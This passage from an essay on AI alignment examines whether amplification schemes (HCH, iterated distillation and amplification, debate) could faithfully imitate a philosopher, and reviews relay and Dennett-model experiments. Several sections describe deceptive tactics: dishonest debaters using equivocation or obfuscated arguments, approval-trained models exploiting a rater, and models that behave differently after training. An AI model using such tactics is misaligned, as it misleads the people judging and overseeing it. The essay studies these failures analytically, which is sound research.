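Christiano later described a form of extended reflection that needs no infinite computer and no society built from scratch. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

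In the discussion under the post, Rafael Harth describes HCH as a family of schemes that vary in who the human is and how long each copy may think, not counting time spent waiting for answers. Whether an hour per copy is enough for superhuman answers depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small tasks done by people who each see only their own part.

Versions of amplification also differ in what the copies may send each other. In the basic version, a copy receives a question and returns an answer. A stronger version allows longer exchanges and lets messages contain pointers, which are references to other copies. If one copy has a useful insight about personal identity, a second copy can send a third a pointer to the first instead of a summary of the insight, and the third can then question the first directly.

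A more restrictive version allows each copy to see only a very short message. This protects the tree from messages that corrupt their reader, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, which one copy could otherwise pass to the rest. But people who see only a few words at a time can do little except follow instructions written in advance, much as a computer follows a program. The fact that HCH contains only people is then much less reassuring, because their judgement hardly affects the result. A philosopher would also struggle to assess an argument one phrase at a time.

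Even with unlimited messages, a group of sensible people can do things that none of them would have chosen, as human societies often do. Careful instructions to the copies might prevent some of this. But builders could make HCH perfectly safe by telling every copy to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so a claim that HCH is safe means little without saying how capable it is. Christiano describes the same trade-off, in which a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect what that person wants.

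### When the definition has more than one solution

HCH is circular, since the machine appears in its own definition. Richard Kennaway asked under Christiano's post how the process could end. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, so does every copy of Hugh, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that it depends on Hugh's policy. Hugh can answer a question himself if he can, and otherwise break it into simpler questions and combine the results. He can also tell each copy how many times the original question has been divided, and a copy can report that it made no progress.

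The circularity causes a subtler problem too. Write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult machine M. HCH is then any machine M that satisfies

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

A solution to an equation like this is called a fixed point, and there may be several. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged and repeats the answer he gets, the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q), which every machine satisfies, including one that always answers "yes".

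The commenter cousin_it described more worrying solutions. The machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into giving the same answer. Or every copy of Hugh might be sure that God exists because that is the machine's answer, though no copy could supply the proof. Each of these machines predicts Hugh perfectly, because consulting it makes Hugh behave as it predicted. Christiano agreed that HCH can have many solutions even when the person is specified exactly. He said builders would have to rule out the bad ones, and shouldn't count on a training method to find the good one.

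The ambiguity disappears if every chain of sub-questions ends in a question that Hugh answers alone, which a fixed limit on the number of levels guarantees. His unaided answers determine what the copies one level up hear, those copies' answers determine what the next level hears, and so on to the top. A copy could still write a brainwashing message, but the message would have to start in some particular copy's reasoning, and an investigator could trace it there. Without a limit, a bad answer can support itself without having started in any copy's reasoning.

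Limiting the number of levels also lets us estimate what the tree could do. When cousin_it proposed ten levels, ten questions per copy and one day of thought each, Christiano guessed that the tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers. He added that most people were less optimistic. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. But each copy has only one day, which, as cousin_it replied, isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus.

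### A question about votes in a small tree

Suppose a philosopher uses a smaller tree, with four levels below the top, to decide how many votes a digital person's million duplicates should have. She and every copy of her may think for one hour and ask five sub-questions.

She might divide the problem into these five questions:

- What justifies giving each person one vote?
- When do two copies count as different people?
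- What would happen under each plausible rule if rich people could buy copies?
- How do existing institutions treat members who can multiply, such as companies that set up subsidiaries?
- What would the duplicates lose if they had to share a vote?

The copy that receives the first question knows several possible justifications. One is that large groups tend to judge well, so she asks whether this holds for groups of duplicates. The copy on the second level sees that the answer depends on whether the voters make independent mistakes, and asks whether a majority becomes more reliable when its members tend to make the same mistakes. The copy on the third level wants a simple case to reason from, so she asks how often a majority of three is right if each voter is right 60% of the time, first with independent errors and then with identical ones.

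A copy on the fourth level can calculate this without knowing anything about digital minds. Independent voters produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time, while voters who always agree do so 60% of the time, the same as a single voter. The copy on the third level concludes that shared mistakes remove the benefit of numbers, and the copy on the second level concludes that this justification gives new duplicates no claim to extra votes. The copy on the first level then compares this with the other justifications. She may find that votes also protect people's interests, and that each duplicate has interests of its own. The philosopher at the top receives five such reports and has the rest of her hour to weigh them.

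The tree contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 copies, counting the philosopher at the top. Each copy thinks for an hour, so the total is 781 hours of thought, or almost twenty weeks of full-time work. A single imitation running at 30 times human speed would need about 26 hours to work through all the tasks in turn. Running the copies in parallel would be much faster, although the levels can't all run at once. The longest chain passes through five copies, so it would take five hours at human speed and 10 minutes at 30 times that speed.

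Those 10 minutes require enough computers to run 625 copies at once, and some of the work is redundant. Vaniver points out that a tree proving mathematical results might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because separate branches don't share their results. Copies in several branches of the voting tree would probably work out their own accounts of personal identity, and these might conflict without anyone noticing. It's unclear whether philosophy can be divided this way, but people want it to work because it would fit nearly five months of one philosopher's thought into 10 minutes.

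### Training a model to replace the tree

A larger tree soon becomes too expensive to run. Iterated distillation and amplification avoids the expense by training a new model after each level of growth, so that one call to the model replaces a whole branch. With imitation as the training method, the loop works like this:

1. Record the philosopher as she answers many questions alone, spending an hour on each, and train a model, M0, to predict her answers.
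2. Give her new questions, and let her put up to five sub-questions to M0 during each hour. This is the amplification step.
3. Train a new model, M1, to predict the answers she gives with M0's help. This is the distillation step.
4. Let her consult M1 instead of M0, and repeat from step 2.

If every step works perfectly, each of M0's answers is worth one hour of her thought. Each of M1's is worth six, because it combines an hour of her own with five answers worth an hour each. Each later model's answers are likewise worth one hour plus five times the value of the previous model's, so the values for M0 through M4 are 1, 6, 31, 156 and 781 hours. M4 should therefore match the whole voting tree in a single call. After ten rounds, an answer is worth about 12 million hours, or 1,400 years of continuous thought.

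The philosopher never spends more than an hour on any answer. If each model needed a thousand recorded answers, M0 to M4 would take 5,000 hours of her time, or about two and a half working years. Each round would add another thousand examples but multiply the thought behind each answer by about five.

Christiano defines a version of HCH that corresponds to this loop. For a prediction method P, the system gives P's prediction of what the person would say after consulting that same system. He distinguishes this from P's prediction of HCH itself, which would probably give better answers. But the training data has to come from recording a philosopher consulting M3, because nobody can record HCH at work. Harth observes that reaching the ideal would take infinitely many rounds of training, so a real project has to stop at some finite depth.

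*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an outline of Christiano's scheme, notes its similarity to AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. In the amplification step, it searched possible continuations from each position, which gave better moves than its immediate choices but took much longer. In the distillation step, it trained itself to choose those better moves immediately. It then searched again using its improved choices. But the rules of Go determine who won, so the results of games could show that a promising idea was bad. The philosophical loop has no such external check, because its only standard is what the philosopher says when she has help.

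### What each round has to preserve

The hope in the outline is that an AI trained this way stays aligned with its user's interests while matching the performance of the best systems. The argument is by induction. If M0 has some good quality and each round preserves it, the final model has it too. For an imitation philosopher, the qualities worth preserving include honesty, a willingness to say "I don't know", and the habit of abandoning an argument after a good objection.

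M0 must have these qualities from the start, and it must keep them when its questions come from a philosopher working on part of a larger problem. A model trained only on her public lectures might have no examples of her admitting that she was stuck, and would then give her a confident answer when she needed to be told that there wasn't one.

Amplification must make the philosopher better at answering questions without making her worse in other ways. She has an hour and five answers to work with, and she can't check everything that went into them. This is manageable in the early rounds, because each answer represents a few hours of work that she could have done herself. By the fourth round, each represents 156 hours. She needs some way to catch mistakes, such as asking the same question in two different forms, and she has to resist answers that are more persuasive than sound.

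Distillation must also lose less quality than the philosopher's answers gained from amplification, or each round will leave the model worse than before. The training questions have to change between rounds, because in round four the philosopher will ask sub-questions that would never have occurred to her in round one, and a fixed set of examples wouldn't prepare the model for them. The model must also learn to answer as she would in general, not just on the training questions, since a model with some other aim might match her answers during training and depart from them later.

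All of this has to hold in every round, and small failures could build up over many rounds. Builders can inspect the loop as it grows, which is a practical advantage over the 2012 proposal. They can compare M3's answers with what the philosopher says when she consults M2. In the early rounds they could also pay her to spend 156 hours, about a month's work, on a question by herself, and see whether M3 reached a similar view.

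OpenAI found early evidence that the loop can work by trying it on five toy tasks, one of which was to find the shortest path between two points on a graph. The researchers knew direct methods for solving these tasks but proceeded as if they didn't. They supplied only small steps, such as joining two paths to make a longer one, and used an algorithm in place of a human to avoid the complications a real person would have introduced. Solving a whole problem by hand from such steps would have taken exponentially more effort, yet the system learned to solve the problems directly. The result shows that repeated distillation can compress a large tree when the steps are simple and always correct. A philosopher's steps are neither, so the result is little evidence about whether her judgement would be preserved.

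The loop also has trouble with questions that depend on large amounts of evidence. A model that learns from millions of observations builds up intermediate results as it goes. In a tree, the copies would have to store those results or work them out again for every question, and either may be impractical. This is less of a problem for philosophy than for medicine, since few ethical arguments depend on that much evidence. But a philosopher's sense of which arguments are promising comes from years of reading, and a tree of one-hour tasks could not easily acquire it if M0 lacked it.

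### From imitation to approval

In the imitative version of the loop, training reduces the difference between the model's answer and the answer the philosopher gives with help. In the approval-based version, the model proposes an answer, the philosopher rates it with help from earlier models, and training increases the rating. Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that worked with him on dividing up reasoning, both came to prefer the approval-based version.

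One reason to train on approval instead of imitation is that, after several rounds, the philosopher and her helpers may produce arguments that the next model is too weak to reproduce. A model trained to imitate them will match the words as best it can, and may produce something that resembles a brilliant argument but is missing an essential step. A model trained on approval can give a simpler argument that it can carry through, and the philosopher can reward it for that.

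Approval can also teach more per example, because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. A measure of similarity may penalise a harmless change of wording as heavily as a missing "not", while a human judge can tell which matters. The philosopher also may not know how to divide some problems into parts she can assign. A model trained on approval can search for a solution, or for a way of dividing the problem, that she would never have thought of but recognises as good. Christiano did not know whether any practical version of HCH would match the full ability of the underlying system. His intuition was that a version based on reinforcement learning probably could and one based on prediction probably could not.

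Training a model on a philosopher's approval gives up much of the faithfulness of imitation. Suppose she would make a hesitant case for giving all duplicates of a voter one shared vote. An imitation should make the same case with the same hesitation. A model trained on her approval might present an elegant argument for giving each duplicate a vote, and she might rate it above anything she could have written. Perhaps she has learned something, or perhaps the model has found a style of argument she can't resist. Her rating would look the same either way. A high rating doesn't even show that she agrees with the conclusion, since philosophers often admire work they disagree with.

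Approval-based training also makes the target of training harder to describe. Perfect imitation at every step leads to HCH, a tree of people, and anyone can think about how people in such a tree would behave. Perfect approval-based training leads to a tree in which people alternate with models that search for whatever answers the people below them will rate highly. An earlier version of *Humans consulting HCH* says that a system maximising the approval of HCH itself would be much more likely to act well than this tree. But nobody can obtain HCH's ratings to train on, so builders have to use the people and models they have.

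The philosopher could try to keep the two methods close by writing her own answer first and then rating the model's answer by how closely it matches hers. But she would still have to read the model's answer, and a persuasive one might change her idea of what she had meant. Imitation can also involve search. If she asks her copies to go through thousands of possible arguments and return the one she would like best, the imitative tree has the same weakness as the other tree. Builders could forbid such requests, but then the tree couldn't solve problems that require search.

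Another compromise is to build the imitative tree first and then use it as the judge for a second model trained on approval. The builders would still have an imitation of the philosopher to compare with the more capable system. But the second model could try out far more arguments on the imitation than any human philosopher would ever read, and training would favour the ones the imitation accepted, even if they were flawed.

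## Can philosophy be done in short pieces?

Immanuel Kant thought about the *Critique of Pure Reason* for about twelve years and then wrote it in a few months. No copy in HCH, the tree of imitations that consult one another, could work like that, because each has only an hour or perhaps a day for its question. Together the copies may do thousands of years of thinking, but this helps philosophy only if many short stretches of thought can replace a long one.

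### Many short thinkers or one long thinker

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a post about aligning narrowly superhuman models, AI systems that could outperform people at particular tasks. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, imagined a business owner who can't write a good contract but could after studying law for a year. Shah hoped that amplification could supply the equivalent of that year of study. A commenter objected that amplification adds people and doesn't give anyone more time. Shah agreed that he had spoken loosely, and suggested instead that 2^100 copies of the owner might together write a contract as good as an expert's.

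The discussion then turned to why anyone would expect HCH to match one person's long thought. Cotra answered with the example of buying a house. There might be hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and dozens of things to check in each neighbourhood, such as safety and price. Cotra would check them all if there were enough time. Many clones of Cotra could instead divide the work, each checking one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine these findings into a judgement of each neighbourhood, and still others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

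The objector replied that this assumes problems divide neatly, and Cotra accepted the point. Christiano said that "a human thinking a long time" was what he had in mind if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would. He added that it isn't clear what it means for a human to think for 10,000 years, or whether such a person would stay trustworthy. Shah thought the comparison didn't need to be literally true, because the argument for safety needs only the weaker claim that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert.

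Shah's weaker claim may be enough for contracts, since lawyers can judge the result. It isn't enough for imitating a philosopher, because the team has to reach the answer the philosopher would have reached after long reflection, not just an impressive one.

The house example also works because Cotra knows in advance what to check. A person who visited all fifty neighbourhoods herself might discover halfway through that she didn't want to live in a city. The clones who measured safety and price would never find this out, because each saw only one neighbourhood and measured only one thing.

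### What a question needs in order to divide

HCH depends on factored cognition, which extends Cotra's kind of division to hard thinking in general. Christiano acknowledged on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that dividing a task might make the work much slower. The pieces should be self-contained. Goldhaber and Evans explain in *Solving math problems by relay* that someone could solve such a piece of a physics problem without knowing that it involved physics.

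This is hard to do with a philosophical question. Someone must see within an hour how to divide the question, before knowing much about the answer. Each copy must fit whatever made her conclusion convincing into a report that the copy above her has time to read. Someone must also be able to notice if a report is wrong.

Looking for objections to an argument meets these conditions fairly well. Suppose a philosopher wants to test the argument that a million duplicates should share one vote because they think alike. One copy can list the premises, several can look for objections to each premise, and others can check whether each objection succeeds. A copy checking whether the duplicates would still think alike after a year apart does not need to know about elections. Christiano points out that people can always divide up a search if they can recognise a good answer, because a large enough group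 can try everything. If a thousand copies looked for a counterexample, only one would have to find it.

Recognizing that a question was badly posed is much harder to divide into pieces. The philosopher with the voting tree began by asking how many votes a million duplicates should have. Schwitzgebel's suggestion, to design AI persons who reproduce at a humanlike pace, replaces that question with one about what kinds of AI persons to create. A philosopher might make this move after months in which every voting rule failed for much the same reason. In the tree, each copy examines one rule and finds one problem. Only the copy above them could see the pattern, and she would have to see it within an hour, in reports from copies who took the question for granted.

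The philosopher could assign one copy to ask whether the question makes sense. This would catch some confusions, but people often recognise a bad question only after failing to answer it, and that copy would not have made those failed attempts. It would probably help more to let every copy reply that her question rests on a doubtful assumption, and to require the copies above her to pass such complaints upward. Those copies would also have only an hour to decide which complaints were serious.

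Knowledge that comes from experience, such as a philosopher's sense of which arguments are promising, is a different problem. Christiano said on AXRP that nobody can find out the height of the Eiffel Tower by breaking the question into simpler ones, whereas a trained model has learned many such facts. He suggested using training to write a large reference manual that the people in the tree could consult, and choosing the manual that most improved their predictions. But he thought that text can hold much less than a neural network, especially when the knowledge is more like a skill.

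### People who saw only part of a task

Experimenters have tried dividing tasks among real people. From September to November 2018, Goldhaber and Evans had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on 40 problems that combined mathematics and programming. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to a new player who had never seen the problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. The relay players worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four of the 40 problems.

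The longest chain had 41 players and made good progress, but nobody fixed a bug in one line of its code. Nobody could understand the whole program and find the bug in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending an entire turn reading a ten-page document. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

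Goldhaber and Evans did not draw a firm conclusion from this. The players were new to the format, many problems received only a few turns, and there was no rigorous comparison with people working alone. A relay also differs from HCH because the work passes from one person to the next instead of dividing into branches. Still, it resembles one way of imitating a philosopher who thinks for a long time, in which each copy continues from the last copy's notes. The bug suggests how that method could fail. A philosopher who makes a subtle mistake on the first day may discover it in the second month, when she knows the subject better, but a new copy would have to discover it while still learning what the notes mean.

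Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review. A different expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. The researchers accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

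The researchers analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Under the scoring rule that gave the best results for each kind of argument, accuracy was 65% with direct quotations and 69% with the additional layer of smaller claims. With that layer, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose each rule after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave accuracies as low as 55% for the same arguments. They also couldn't establish that the additional layer helped.

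Under one of the scoring rules, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert writing rebuttals could use only quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

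Philosophical arguments often fail in this way too, with true premises that don't quite support the conclusion. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in the critic's own words, which would let a philosopher say what was missing. It would be harder to help judges accept the true claims they rejected. In half of those twelve cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reader might learn from two paragraphs of description that a film was avant-garde, though the reviewer never said so in any one sentence. Some philosophical books also persuade readers gradually, using many cases to make a view seem natural. A copy who saw only one of those cases would have little reason to change her mind.

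Language models had similar trouble in an early test by EleutherAI, an open research group. As arithmetic expressions became more deeply nested, the model made more mistakes, and one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong. If all 781 copies in the voting tree had to be right, and each was independently right 99% of the time, the whole tree would be right about once in 2,600 attempts. For most philosophical questions, a single error matters less than it does in arithmetic, because the philosopher at the top weighs several considerations and may reach the right conclusion even if one report is mistaken. But this helps only if the reports don't all depend on the same error.

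### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to judge a large tree of reasoning without checking all of it. Two AI systems argue for different answers in short turns, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one system's argument has a weak point, its opponent should lead the judge to it. The judge only has to check one path through the argument, and can trust the rest because the opponent chose not to attack it.

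Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked with Christiano and others to test this with people in place of the AI systems. As Barnes explained on AXRP, the debaters knew physics and the judges were online workers who mostly didn't. One question was what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. A dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. Each part looked fine to a judge who saw only that part.

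The team's remedy was to save a copy of each debater when they made a statement. The opponent could later ask that copy what it had meant, and the copy would not know which answer would be convenient. Imitations of philosophers could be saved in the same way. If a copy in the voting tree wrote that every person deserves a vote, another copy could ask the version of her saved at that moment whether "person" included a duplicate made five minutes ago. Human philosophers can't be copied, so they have to put such questions to colleagues who have already heard the objection and know which answer would help them.

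The team found no remedy for a problem that Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater picks a claim that would be true if their answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if their answer were wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends it with another claim of the same kind, and so on. Eventually the argument is large and almost certainly contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

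Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. A judge could probably see through this argument, because there is a much simpler proof that factors exist. The arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes later told AXRP that the team had constructed several such arguments and found them convincing as examples, but had not shown robustly by experiment that debaters could win with them.

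Copies in an imitative tree could build an argument like this by accident, even though they aren't trying to deceive one another. Each copy would check her own step and find it plausible. The philosopher at the top might strongly doubt the conclusion but have no idea where to look for the error. Philosophers already face this situation with some paradoxes, and they usually keep doubting the conclusion and work on the paradox for years. A copy could at least report that she found an argument valid but did not believe its conclusion.

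Debate had other early disappointments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave readers arguments and counter-arguments about a passage they could only partly see, and their accuracy did not improve. Later experiments with longer debates on similar questions had better results, but those questions had answers in a text, so the debaters could support their claims with quotations.

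Theorists have since worked on obfuscation directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when spelled out in steps a human can judge. A protocol from 2025 offers a partial solution. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each, without finding the false one. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and argue that it is too high or too low. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails can't do this reliably, so an honest estimator can win without using much more computing power than the prover.

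An honest prover can also win, as long as its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The protocol therefore protects against false answers better than it establishes true ones. That is reasonable for philosophy, where a cautious builder would prefer "not proven" to a confident mistake. But many philosophical arguments are long deductions in which every step matters, and these are not stable. The protocol also needs a judge who can settle the simplest claims at the end of the debate. In philosophy those claims may be intuitions about cases, on which competent judges disagree. Researchers also don't yet know how expensive it is to train models by debate.

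### Good people in a system nobody understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection with Christiano in 2018, arguing that a system made of trustworthy parts need not be trustworthy. He used a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies. Searle used it to argue that following rules is not understanding. Yudkowsky argued instead that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't, and that the person's values would then have no influence on what it says, so they couldn't even use it to order the food they like.

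Yudkowsky asked how copies who each live for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic could invent an advanced technique for training neural networks. Each copy might learn algebra by evening, but none could learn enough to understand the technique. He thought that if the copies succeeded anyway, they would have to be carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. They could not tell whether the program would do good or harm, and their own decency would not affect which it did.

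Christiano replied that systems become dangerous when something in them searches hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such search, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. He said he did not rely on the principle that a system with good parts is good. He agreed that well-meaning copies could set up a dangerous search, and that amplification fails if the copies cannot gain ability without one. He thought they really disagreed about whether cognitive work can be divided into pieces, and hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

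They also disagreed about where the process leads. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that plays the board game Go and finds somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. He argued that we shouldn't assume it keeps improving forever, and that without the results of real games, its own estimates are the only measure of how well it plays. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

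For philosophy, Yudkowsky's challenge seems strongest where the answer depends on ideas that take longer than a copy's lifetime to learn. A philosopher with an hour can sensibly judge whether a case about duplicates is a counterexample, but not a new theory of personal identity that takes three weeks to understand. Her approval of a summary is weak evidence about the theory. Christiano's reply is better suited to preventing a disaster than to getting the philosophy right. He expected imperfect imitations to make plenty of mistakes, and wanted a setup in which being "a lot dumber" would not make them dangerous.

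Yudkowsky was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he believed could do good things. He objected that Christiano's plan didn't allow for one.

### Letting each copy think for weeks

An obvious fix is to give every copy three weeks instead of an hour. A copy could then learn a new theory, try several ways of dividing the question, and notice that they all failed. The tree would also need fewer levels, so less would depend on short reports. Running time would not be a serious obstacle. At 30 times human speed, three 40-hour weeks would take four hours, and the longest chain in the voting tree would take 20 hours instead of 10 minutes.

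The training data is a much bigger problem. As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano's plan limits copies to a day because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. If each model again needs a thousand recorded answers, and each answer takes three weeks instead of an hour, one philosopher would need 60 years to produce the data for one model and 300 years for the five models that replace the voting tree. A model already trained on a lot of human writing might need far fewer examples, but even fifty would take three years for each model.

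Builders could divide the recording among hundreds of philosophers. In the discussion of *Solving math problems by relay*, one commenter assumed that any such system would have to imitate people in general, because no individual could provide enough data. The result would be a blend of many philosophers, and its three weeks of thought might not match what any of them would have done.

Another option is to record the philosopher's reasoning as it happens, so that three weeks of work provide thousands of small examples instead of one. The model would learn to predict her next step and then run for weeks by building on its own earlier steps. This needs much less of her time. But small errors would carry into every later step, and the longer the model runs, the more its work would depend on notes it wrote itself instead of hers.

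Long tasks are also less predictable. If a philosopher answers a narrow question twice, with an hour each time, she will probably say much the same thing. If she has three weeks, her answer may depend on which book she picked up on the second day. A model trained on her final answer gets only one of the many she might have given. The model is also harder to check, because an answer that differs from hers could be a failure of imitation or one she might have reached herself.

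Short tasks also make the work easier for outsiders to follow. Another commenter in the relay discussion compared this to an office where everyone just does their job. An outsider can learn what such an office is doing by following the official messages. A copy who thinks for weeks, however, does most of her work between messages. Builders could record that work, but someone would have to read and understand the record.

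A builder could give a few copies weeks to think and use thousands of short-lived ones to look up facts, search for counterexamples and check individual steps. This is closer to how a philosopher works with research assistants, and it would need fewer long recordings than a tree in which every copy thinks for weeks. The quality of the philosophy would then depend mostly on the few long-running copies, which would have to reproduce how a particular person thinks and not just her answers to short questions.

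## How well do current models imitate philosophers?

The most direct test of an imitation philosopher used a model of Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness, free will and religion. The model, which Eric Schwitzgebel helped to build, dates from 2022 and is primitive by current standards. But Dennett was still alive, so the experimenters could ask people who knew his work to tell his answers from the model's.

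### The Dennett model

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of text across hundreds of billions of words. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower body of text. Dennett gave them all his work that existed in digital form, and they used 15 books and 269 articles, about two million words. They trained the model on this material four times over.

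Dennett then answered ten questions in writing, on subjects such as the self, animal suffering and whether a robot could have beliefs. His answers ran from 40 to 122 words. The researchers put the same questions to the model as an interview and collected four answers to each. They discarded any answer more than five words shorter than Dennett's, one that discussed Dennett in the third person, and one that might have caused offence, but they never selected answers for quality. They cut longer answers off at the end of a sentence.

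Participants saw Dennett's answer mixed in with the model's four and had to pick his, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also rated how closely each answer resembled what Dennett might say, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("exactly"). Most of the ordinary participants had never heard of Dennett, so they looked for the answer by a real human philosopher. Each ordinary participant saw only five of the questions.

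| Group | People | Correct choices | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Dennett and Strasser nominated the experts, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett's work. The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80% right, but they got 51%. Someone who recognised Dennett's answer on about four questions in ten and guessed on the rest would get the same score. The blog readers, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy, did about as well. The ordinary participants' score did not differ significantly from chance.

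The five-way choice overstates how well the model imitates Dennett, though, because the model gets four attempts at each question and fools an expert if any one of them looks more like Dennett than Dennett's own answer does. People who consult an imitation philosopher would usually ask once, so the ratings are a better guide to what they would get. The experts' average rating of 2.34 is closer to "a little like" Dennett than to "somewhat like" him.

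Some of the experts' successes had little to do with philosophy. They did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used surnames, and some participants noticed. A developer could remove that clue without making the model reason any more like Dennett.

The experts' failures are harder to interpret. Only five of the 25 experts recognised Dennett's answer about robots, in which he denied that today's smart machines have beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents. Eleven chose an answer from the model saying that some existing robots already have beliefs. That answer fitted Dennett's early work, which seemed to allow that fairly simple machines have beliefs. Dennett later told the researchers he wished he had added that he regarded chess computers as very limited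 agents with beliefs about the board. The model's answer may have matched Dennett's books better than his own short reply did. Anyone measuring fidelity has to decide whether the imitation should match the books or the reply.

The model also made mistakes that only an informed reader would catch. In one answer it wrote that chimpanzees are very unlikely to be able to suffer, and compared treating them humanely to treating a stone well. In another it described consciousness as a great unmeasured force in the universe. The experts rated both answers 1.20. Ordinary participants rated the consciousness answer 3.59, above their average for Dennett's real answers. People who don't know a philosopher's work well are therefore poor at monitoring an imitation, and might prefer its worst answers.

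### Style, positions, verdicts and changes of mind

A model of Schwitzgebel might reproduce his style, with its odd examples and open doubts, and state positions he has published, such as his suggestion that AI persons should reproduce at a humanlike pace. A better model would predict his verdict on a case he has never discussed, for instance two duplicates who vote separately and merge into one person the next day. It would also predict his changes of mind, including which objection would make him abandon his suggestion about reproduction and what he would believe afterward. A model that hasn't learned how he reasons can still learn his style and positions from his writings, but it would have trouble predicting new verdicts or changes of mind.

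The Dennett experiment tested style and stated positions together. Its questions covered themes from across his published work, so a model could do well by restating his familiar views. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found little verbatim copying. The model's 3,240 words of answers shared only 21 runs of six or more words with the training texts, mostly stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". But the experiment could not distinguish new thoughts from old ones expressed in new words.

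The experiment did not test whether the model would give way to objections where Dennett would. The training also gave it little chance to learn how he changed his mind. The researchers cut his work into 1,828 segments and paired each with a blank prompt, so the model had no labels showing which of two conflicting passages came later. In one of its answers, Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* was due to appear the next year, although he had published it in 2003. A model trained this way mixes every stage of a career together and cannot distinguish an abandoned view from a current one. That makes it a poor starting point for the amplification loop, which needs a philosopher who learns from the reports she receives.

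Most evidence about how well models imitate people on unseen cases comes from outside philosophy. Hanna's models of chess players and Park and colleagues' models of survey participants show that a model can learn something about an individual that carries over to new material. But people can usually answer a survey question in a few seconds without working anything out, whereas a philosopher might reach a verdict on merging voters only after a week of argument.

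Other imitations of thinkers have had less careful tests. Before modelling Dennett, Schwitzgebel and colleagues made trial models of Kant, from English translations, and of Schwitzgebel, from his blog of more than a million words. Even the smaller of the two versions of GPT-3 they tried could sometimes sustain an argument for several hundred words, but they ran the recognition experiment only on the Dennett model. They also describe an art project, "Chomsky Vs Chomsky", in which visitors to a virtual room question an imitation of the linguist Noam Chomsky aloud and hear replies that sound almost indistinguishable from recordings of him. Some replies are complete speeches that the makers prepared in advance and tied to keywords. Visitors might find this imitation more convincing than the Dennett model, though it contains much less of a philosopher's reasoning.

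### Predicting how an expert judges an argument

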